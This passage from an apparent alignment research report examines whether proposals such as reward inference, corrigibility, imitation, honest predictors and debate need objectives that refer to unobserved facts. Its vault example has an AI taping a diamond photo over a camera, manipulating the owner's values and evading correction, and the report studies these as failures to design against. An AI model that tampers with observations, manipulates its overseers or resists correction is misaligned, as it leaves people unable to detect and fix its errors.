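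Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications that it can match to objects in the model it learns. For the vault, the designers would have to write a specification that a diamond meets and a glass copy doesn't, before they know what the agent's model will contain.

### Teaching the reference with labels

Designers could write the translation by hand for a model of positions in space. For a learned model with unnamed variables, they would probably train a function f that takes the system's variables and returns whether the diamond is there. The training labels come from a person who looks at the evidence and answers "yes" or "no". Her label depends on the diamond only through what she has seen, so it is also a signal.

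The designers then face the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator again, and the simulator fits the labels at least as well. If training turns f into the simulator, the designers will say their objective is about the diamond, but the objective will depend on the footage. Switching from the signal to the latent variable moves the problem from the reward to the definition of the variable.

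The difficulty also applies to concepts other than diamonds. A comment under Demski's post points out that if training judges a model only by its outputs, it can't distinguish a model that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned how the feedback arises.

This shows only that labels alone leave the choice of concept open, not that they must teach the wrong one. Something else has to settle the choice, such as the learner's existing concepts or information from inside the model. Demski suggests giving feedback on how a system thinks as well as on what it does. A designer could then tell the system that manipulating people rests on a wrong interpretation of its goal. The system would treat all feedback as evidence about what people want, not as the final standard. To give such feedback, though, someone has to find out how the system is thinking through another channel.

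### Concepts that useful models share

If the system already has a variable for diamonds, the labels only need to single it out. Wentworth expects systems to have such variables for some concepts. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that studying one tree teaches it something about the others. The pattern helps anyone make predictions, whether or not they share our other ideas.

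Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn this into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, learn models of the same environment. They assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the value of the latent variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The variable accounts for everything they have in common.
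- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ is enough to determine the latent variable without the other.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Two parts of the gas that are far apart have the same temperature, so it can be determined from either one. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one part gives no information about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent variable also meets the mediation condition, Alice's natural latent variable is a function of it. Bob's variable must account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's variable can be recovered from either one, so Bob's variable must determine it. Alice can be certain of a translation only if her variable can be recovered this way, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. If the conditions hold approximately, Bob's variable determines Alice's approximately.

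This suggests an answer to de Blanc's temperature example. If classical and quantum physics make the same predictions about measurements on separate parts of the gas, and the temperature can be determined from each measurement, then whatever the quantum model uses to explain why the measurements match will also determine the temperature. The agent can then keep its goal even if its new model doesn't include atoms.

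The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent variable exists, and often there isn't one. Depression may not have one, if no part of the cluster reveals the rest. The theorem also doesn't provide the translation, so designers still have to find it, perhaps with labels. Its guarantee covers only what each set of observations reveals. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the images from two cameras in the vault, and one trick can fool both. Each image reveals whether the screens show a diamond, so that fact may translate. Neither reveals whether the diamond is in the vault, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation for the variable that the designers care about. They would need evidence unaffected by the trick.

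Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must pick out the likely meanings before they hear the word. Neural networks appear to contain representations of concepts that people recognise, and researchers have had some success combining parts of separately trained networks. Lang and Forré rely on similar hopes when they suggest building a model of the rater's beliefs from a large pretrained model. They compare the linear translation this requires with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

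This evidence is encouraging for ordinary concepts such as diamonds and trees, but weaker for tampering that exploits something people have no concept of. A system may also have the right concept and still pursue something else, just as someone can learn what people mean by happiness without caring about it. Designers who know that a model represents diamonds still have to make its objective depend on that representation.

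### Separating the problems

Demski thinks discussions of pointers mix several problems together. He lists five, assuming that optimising an approximate version of human values almost never works well. The examples in the last column apply his list to the vault.

| Problem | What goes wrong | In the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't evaluate a whole world by their own values | The owner can't check everything a plan would change outside the vault |
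| Compressed pointers | Nobody can write out all human values, so the system needs a short instruction that leads it to learn them | The owner can only say "protect what I care about" |
| Identifiability | Many combinations of values and beliefs fit the same behaviour | The owner's marks also fit someone who likes covered lenses |
| Ontology mismatch | The system's model lacks the variables that people's values depend on | The system models particles and has no variable for diamonds |
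| Wireheading and manipulation | A system that is still learning people's values can gain by changing them | The system persuades the owner to prefer the photograph |

Demski reads Wentworth's post as mainly about the ontology mismatch. Even an AI that knew a person's values and beliefs exactly wouldn't know how to pursue them in a model with different variables. Identifiability is also hard without a mismatch, and Armstrong has argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't fix it, because a learner could still infer the reverse of the right values.

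Demski also doubts that finding the best translation is the right aim, because sometimes there is no good one. He starts instead from what the person would want from a helper whose model she can't understand. She would want its estimate of a latent variable to track the true value, as she understands "true value" in her own model. She wouldn't want it to aim for agreement with her estimate, since the easiest way to get that might be to fool her.

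She may even trust the helper's estimate more than her own. Demski describes a psychiatrist who has just won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust this person's judgment of how depressed someone is over their own, even if they couldn't follow the theory. By this standard, the vault's owner and its AI don't need to share a variable for the diamond, but she does need good grounds for trusting the AI's reports. Those grounds can include the AI's design as well as its behaviour, but they are still evidence that she has received and interpreted, so a system that can shape this evidence can also shape her trust.

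### Whether there is a true value to track

One objection to the ghost example was that if there are no ghosts, an AI can ignore their happiness. Demski responded with a harder version. In it, a person, like nearly everyone she knows, lives by the rule of keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy, and this is her reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering her relatives. If she learns that there are no ghosts, she could keep these values without the explanation, drop them and live for pleasure and beauty, or keep only some of them. She may not trust her first reaction. A helper has to work out which revision of her values she would endorse after careful thought, and can't do that by matching her old variables to the world.

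Some commenters think that such cases are rare or misdescribed. One, replying to Demski's post, argues that few of a person's values depend on ghosts, so someone who stops believing in them will still protect her family. Another says that people who light incense for ghosts may also do it to follow custom or because they like incense, and if there are no ghosts, it isn't clear which of these explanations describes what they value. That commenter objects to treating human values as a single precise target, and another doubts that people have utility functions.

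These doubts count against Wentworth's idealised agent, which has one utility function with definite inputs. They count for less in the vault example, because the owner can be vague about what she values, and inconsistent about much of it, and still prefer a safe diamond to a picture of one.

Some readers of Wentworth's post questioned whether people care about true values at all. They suggested that people want their friends to be happy, and not merely to seem happy, because a false impression usually comes to light and hurts later. On this view, people care about what they will eventually believe. That may explain many cases, but not the plaque on the spacecraft. The customer will never find out whether the engraver left her name off, so if she objects to a blank plaque, she can't be trying to avoid a later disappointment.

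## Whether every reduction of the alignment problem needs such a target

One claim from the start of the report is still untested. It is that every reduction of the alignment problem to one smaller problem, such as inferring what a person wants or building a system that predicts honestly, eventually needs an objective that refers to a latent variable.

A function of the history can replace an objective on the state, provided that someone works out from the history what happened. So the claim that every reduction needs a latent target is easiest to test by asking who has to infer an unobserved fact. A proposal needs a latent target if the system's own objective depends on such a fact. It moves the target elsewhere if the objective uses only signals but people have to get an unobserved fact right for the proposal to work. Otherwise, it avoids the target.

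There is some reason to doubt that every reduction needs a latent target. Apart from rewards on the whole history, the remedies for tampering that Everitt and colleagues describe either define the objective by a latent variable that the agent can't influence, such as the reward its designers intended, or judge future situations by something as it is now, such as the present reward function. Only the first technique involves a latent target, and they note that latent variables are harder to specify and take more computation.

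### Inferring a person's reward function

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a version of direct learning in which an AI learns about a person's reward function from her actions. The target is that reward function, which is latent by design.

As in other direct learning, the designers have to supply the likelihood, which is the probability that the human takes each action under each reward function she might have. According to Everitt and colleagues, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive it by assuming that people are Boltzmann rational, a model of human mistakes that Emmons and colleagues also use.

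In the vault, the system might start out thinking that the owner is equally likely to want a safe diamond or a good picture of one. Suppose she picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10d)), where d is the difference in value to her. The system learns almost nothing from her preference for guarding over doing nothing, because the two options score 0.9 and 0.5 whichever she wants. It learns more from her response to the offer of a photograph over the lens, which an owner who wants the diamond refuses 98% of the time and one who wants the picture refuses 29% of the time. After one refusal, the system is 77% confident that she wants the diamond, and after three it is about 98% confident.

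This likelihood assumes that the record of her choices is genuine. Everitt and colleagues point out that data someone has tampered with need not look like the choices of a rational person. If a fault in the log adds a single false acceptance of the photograph, the system's confidence falls from 98% to about 50%, because an owner who wanted the diamond would accept only 2% of the time. A better likelihood would allow for errors in the log, but the designers would have to estimate how often those errors occur.

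The reward function also has to apply to something. Everitt and colleagues say that when the system can't observe the full state, designers have to restate the intended task as a function of the system's beliefs. The system then has to represent what the owner cares about, which is the pointers problem. Without a latent reward function, the system would have to treat the owner's choices or ratings as the reward itself, so it would seek her approval.

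### The feedback people would have given

Everitt and colleagues describe another way to learn a reward function without giving the agent a reason to manipulate it. The designers choose a fixed policy that should have very little influence on the people who give feedback. The agent then maximises the reward function that those people would have given it if it had followed that policy. Everitt and colleagues call this the counterfactual reward function.

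In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user changes its settings can predict that she would have corrected them if it had followed that policy, so it gathers diamonds. Under the same kind of assumptions as before, its only incentive to influence the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

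The agent can learn how people's feedback depends on events, so the designers don't have to supply a likelihood, provided that the process that produces the feedback is stable and works the same way under the safe policy as in reality. But the target is still latent, since it concerns a course of events that didn't happen, and estimating it can take a lot of computation.

The agent may also ignore a genuine correction. Suppose the vault's system brings in guard dogs and the owner, who is afraid of them, changes the reward function to forbid them. She would not have made this change under the safe policy, which brings in no dogs, so the system may disregard it. The method also protects her feedback only from the system's influence, not from her own oversights. If she would have written "reward a diamond on the screen" even without interference, the system will still tape the lens.

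### Doing what the user wants, and accepting correction

Even a system that only tries to do what the user wants must make the same kind of inference as one that learns her whole reward function. If she tells it to keep her diamond safe, it observes the instruction but must infer what she means by "safe" and what condition the diamond is in. It could avoid both inferences by checking only whether she is satisfied with the result, but then its objective would be her approval.

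Another proposal is to build a system that lets people correct it, so that an error in its first objective matters less. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function will last. Such an agent has no reason to resist a correction, and it doesn't need to estimate what anyone intended.

This has drawbacks. Such an agent may push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, take them out to make room for diamonds. It also doesn't prepare for corrections it could have foreseen. An agent that is uncertain about its future reward function can plan for several possibilities, which may make it more careful about side effects.

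Whether an agent accepts correction may depend on its learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA may lead an agent to protect its reward function, while Q-learning may not. SARSA learns from the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning assumes the agent will take the action it currently estimates to be best.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest a combination in which the agent infers its reward function, and so prepares for corrections, but plans as if the inference process will never change. The agent then has no reason to prevent people from changing that process. If the inference goes wrong, they can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function.

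Accepting corrections helps only if people notice that something needs correcting. If the current reward function scores the camera image, a correctable system still has a reason to tape a picture of the diamond over the lens. The owner then sees a diamond and has no reason to intervene. Designers could reward the system for keeping her able to correct it, but that ability depends on what she understands about the vault, which no one observes either. Correctability therefore changes the latent target from the state of the vault to the understanding of the people who make the corrections.

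### Imitating people

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth calls matching latent variables between models the main conceptual barrier to alignment, with one major exception, "pure human-mimicking AI". An imitator learns to do what a person would do in the same situation. Its training loss compares its predictions with the person's recorded actions, which are observations. The person may have acted on beliefs about unobserved things, but the objective doesn't refer to them. If the recordings were made before training, the imitator also can't improve its score by changing them.

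Wentworth says this approach has mostly unrelated problems, which come largely from the shortcomings of people, especially groups of people. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives examples from self-driving cars. Many drivers roll through stop signs where the law requires a full stop, and a car that imitates them perfectly will do the same.

An imitation model can also improve on average while becoming more dangerous. Drivers on a wide road keep a little to the left or right, so the model has to spread its predictions over many acceptable paths. Such scenes are very common, and the model can reduce its loss by predicting this spread slightly better. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare this gain with the penalty for failing to avoid a rare hazard.

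In an illustrative case, a hazard appears in one scene in 100,000, and every human driver avoids it. Model A avoids it with probability 0.5 and model B with probability 0.99. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to what the driver did, so A's loss in that scene is 0.68 higher than B's. Averaged over all scenes, the difference is 0.000007. If A's loss on routine scenes is 0.001 lower than B's, A has the better average, although it hits the hazard half the time.

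Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a model trained to imitate what people write may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, that its developers never specified.

An imitator also can't be expected to do much that people can't. In the vault, it would guard the diamond as a competent person would, and wouldn't look for plans too complicated for anyone to follow. This makes it safer, but removes much of the reason to build it. The human simulator is also an imitator and has the same limit.

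The exception covers only pure imitation. Developers who first imitate people and then train on ratings are again using an objective on human approval. Developers who want to imitate only careful drivers have to find out which drivers are careful, and they can't tell that from recordings of ordinary trips.

### Generalising from many requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose reducing alignment to generalisation, a trained model's ability to do well on cases it hasn't seen. In their framework, designers write many specific requirements instead of one objective that captures everything they want. They train the model on some of these requirements and test whether it also meets others.

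Each requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of examples and a threshold τ for an acceptable loss. For self-driving, one requirement might be to predict ordinary human driving well enough, and another to keep the probability of a collision low in hazardous situations. If 𝒯 is the distribution from which requirements come, the aim is to find a model h that minimises

P₍ℓ, D, τ₎∼𝒯 [ E_{x∼D} ℓ(h, x) > τ ]

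This is the probability that the model fails a randomly drawn requirement. Once the model has met a requirement, doing better on it brings no benefit. Model A could therefore no longer make up for hitting hazards by predicting routine driving more accurately.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing is necessary. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and designers want to rule out a model that fails more than 1% of requirements by a margin of more than 0.1. By the paper's formula, the designers need 600 newly drawn requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples. A model that should be ruled out then has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The model has to be finished before the test, and if designers use the results to improve it, they need a new test.

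The guarantees for training are weaker. The training method repeatedly increases the weight of the requirements that the models fail, and returns a random mixture of the resulting models. If some model can meet every requirement by some margin, and the learning algorithm finds a good model for any set of weights, the mixture will probably meet all the training requirements. How many requirements a model must train on before it meets unseen ones is an open question.

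None of this uses a latent target, because designers calculate each loss from examples. But the guarantees cover only the requirements in 𝒯. If every requirement for the vault depends on camera footage, a system that tapes the lens can meet all of them, including the ones it didn't train on. Requirements that involve opening the vault would expose the tampering if they came up often enough. If they make up one requirement in a thousand, a test with 600 requirements has a 55% chance of including none of them.

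Testing on requirements left out of training still has an advantage over adding cameras to the training objective. Training doesn't reward the system for gaming those requirements, so a trick that works on the training requirements may fail on them. This advantage is smaller when all the requirements share the same weakness.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open whether a given set of requirements captures what people intend. They suggest that an AI could generate requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that this AI might share blind spots with the model it tests. Their approach therefore still depends on a latent target, but now at the point where a person or an AI chooses the requirements.

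### An honest predictor

A system that only makes honest predictions could help people choose actions, or check other systems' actions, without pursuing an outcome of its own. Christiano and colleagues see eliciting latent knowledge as a reduction of this kind. They suggest that honest answers to even very narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very general and powerful AI. These questions would be about plain facts about the world, such as whether a camera shows what is really in a room.

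Bengio and colleagues propose training a predictor to be honest from the start, as part of a design called Scientist AI. The predictor should approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a broad prior and a fixed dataset. Training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions on the world.

The dataset has to distinguish facts from claims. A direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement goes in as a fact. Nearly everything else goes in as a claim, with its source and date. For example, the dataset can truthfully record that the Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whether the Earth is accelerating upward is a separate latent variable, and the predictor should give that a very low probability of being true because it fits badly with the rest of the data.

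Bengio and colleagues' design allows people to ask two different questions, "would someone say that the diamond is safe?" and "is the diamond safe?". The human simulator answers the first when people mean the second. In their design, whenever the predictor explains why someone made a claim, it must include the truth of the claim among the variables it considers.

Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn these variables correctly because one fact can explain many claims, as when a compound's property explains similar reports from different authors at different times. But a variable for what experts believe could explain the same reports, and would differ from the truth only where experts are wrong. Bengio and colleagues reply that a variable with the wrong meaning would fit the related evidence less well, including measurements, logical consequences and contradicting claims. This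 reply is most convincing where a measurement could reveal the error, and less so for tampering that no record in the dataset would expose.

Bengio and colleagues describe their assumptions about meaning as premises to test in any working system. They list requirements for separating facts from claims but don't give a finished algorithm for doing it. In the vault, for example, that algorithm would have to record that the camera showed a diamond, not that a diamond was there. They acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a predictor could have beliefs that it can't express as statements.

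### Safety and the choice of harm

The safety argument for this predictor doesn't assume that training makes it perfectly honest. Designers choose a harmful event H, and a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing a prediction, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of H. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the estimated increase reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the prediction. A predictor is dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a separate, overall limit.

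Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. Before training starts, some share of the predictors at each level of training loss is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C limits how much training can increase it. As an illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Given such a C, the proof takes a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because causing a major harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after its deployment. They support both claims with informal arguments and a more technical analysis, but don't measure either number. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

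The guardrail can also check proposed actions, and in the vault example, whether it blocks taping the lens depends on how H is defined. If the fallback is to do nothing and H is the loss of the diamond, doing nothing and taping the lens each lead to H with probability 0.5. Taping doesn't raise the log-odds of H, so the guardrail allows it. If H is instead an empty vault with a diamond on the screen, its probability is 0 when the system does nothing and 0.495 when it tapes the lens. With a minimum probability of 0.001 to keep the log-odds finite, taping raises them by about 6.9, so the guardrail blocks it at any reasonable threshold.

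Bengio and colleagues accept that a definition of a harmful event H that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that H doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor isn't trained to avoid it. This is a good answer for a predictor that people consult, but a weaker one for a planner that searches for actions that pass the guardrail, since the planner would be optimising against H. The paper leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor out of scope.

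The proposal therefore needs latent variables for the truth of claims. Without them, the predictor would be another imitator, learning only what people say. The proposal also leaves people to decide which unobserved events count as harm.

### A written specification over a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that designers write a safety specification over an explicit model of the world and then look for a proof that the system meets it. The specification for the vault could require that the diamond stay inside with probability at least 0.9. It would refer to the diamond directly, because the model has a variable for it.

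This is the clearest case of a latent target. It has an advantage over a learned model with unnamed variables, because people can read the specification and check what it refers to. But the model may be wrong. If it has no state in which a glass copy sits on the pedestal, someone could prove in the model that the diamond is safe under a plan that, in the real vault, swaps it for a copy. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee has a similar limit, because it measures danger by the probabilities that the data support, which may differ from the true ones.

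A larger model can include more ways for things to go wrong, but it is harder to write, and proofs about it are likely to be harder to find. If engineers train the model instead of writing it, they again have to find out which of its variables represents the diamond.

Designers could instead write the specification over observations, for example that the camera always shows a diamond. That specification would be easier to check, but taping the lens would satisfy it with probability 0.99. Specifying observations works only where they show whether people got what they wanted. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound proof checker tests for exactly what people want.

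### Amplification and debate

Amplification and debate keep human judgment as the reference and try to improve it. In amplification, a person works on a hard question with AI assistants that help with parts of it. In debate, two systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which is more convincing. Supporters hope that an assistant or an opponent would point out the photograph over the lens. Whether this is enough is disputed. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor may learn things that even well-assisted people don't understand, and Wentworth observes that some actions may not fit into a person's model of the world. A supporter can reply that the judge doesn't need to understand the whole plan if she can follow the one objection that matters. The judge still has to get the latent fact right, even though it doesn't appear in the objective.

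### The proposals compared

Not every reduction of the alignment problem needs a latent target, because pure imitation has none. The other proposals either have one or depend on people to judge something they can't observe.

| Proposal | Unobserved fact | Verdict | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a person's reward function | What she wants | Needs a latent target | Designers must supply the rule that links her wants to her behaviour |
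| Counterfactual reward function | What feedback she would have given without interference | Needs a latent target | The system may ignore genuine corrections |
| Doing what the user wants | What she means, and whether it has happened | Needs a latent target | The system has to infer both |
| Staying correctable | Whether something has gone wrong | Moves it to the people who correct the system | They can correct only what they notice |
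| Imitating people | None in the objective | Avoids it | The system copies human faults and can't be expected to do much that people can't |
| Generalising from many requirements | Whether the requirements capture what people intend | Moves it to whoever chooses the requirements | The guarantees cover only the chosen distribution |
| Honest predictor | Whether claims are true | Needs a latent target | Designers must separate facts from claims and define harm |
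| Specification over a world model | The state that the specification describes | Needs a latent target | The model must include the ways that things can go wrong |
| Amplification and debate | Whether the judge's conclusion is true | Moves it to the assisted judge | Whether help makes her judgment good enough is disputed |
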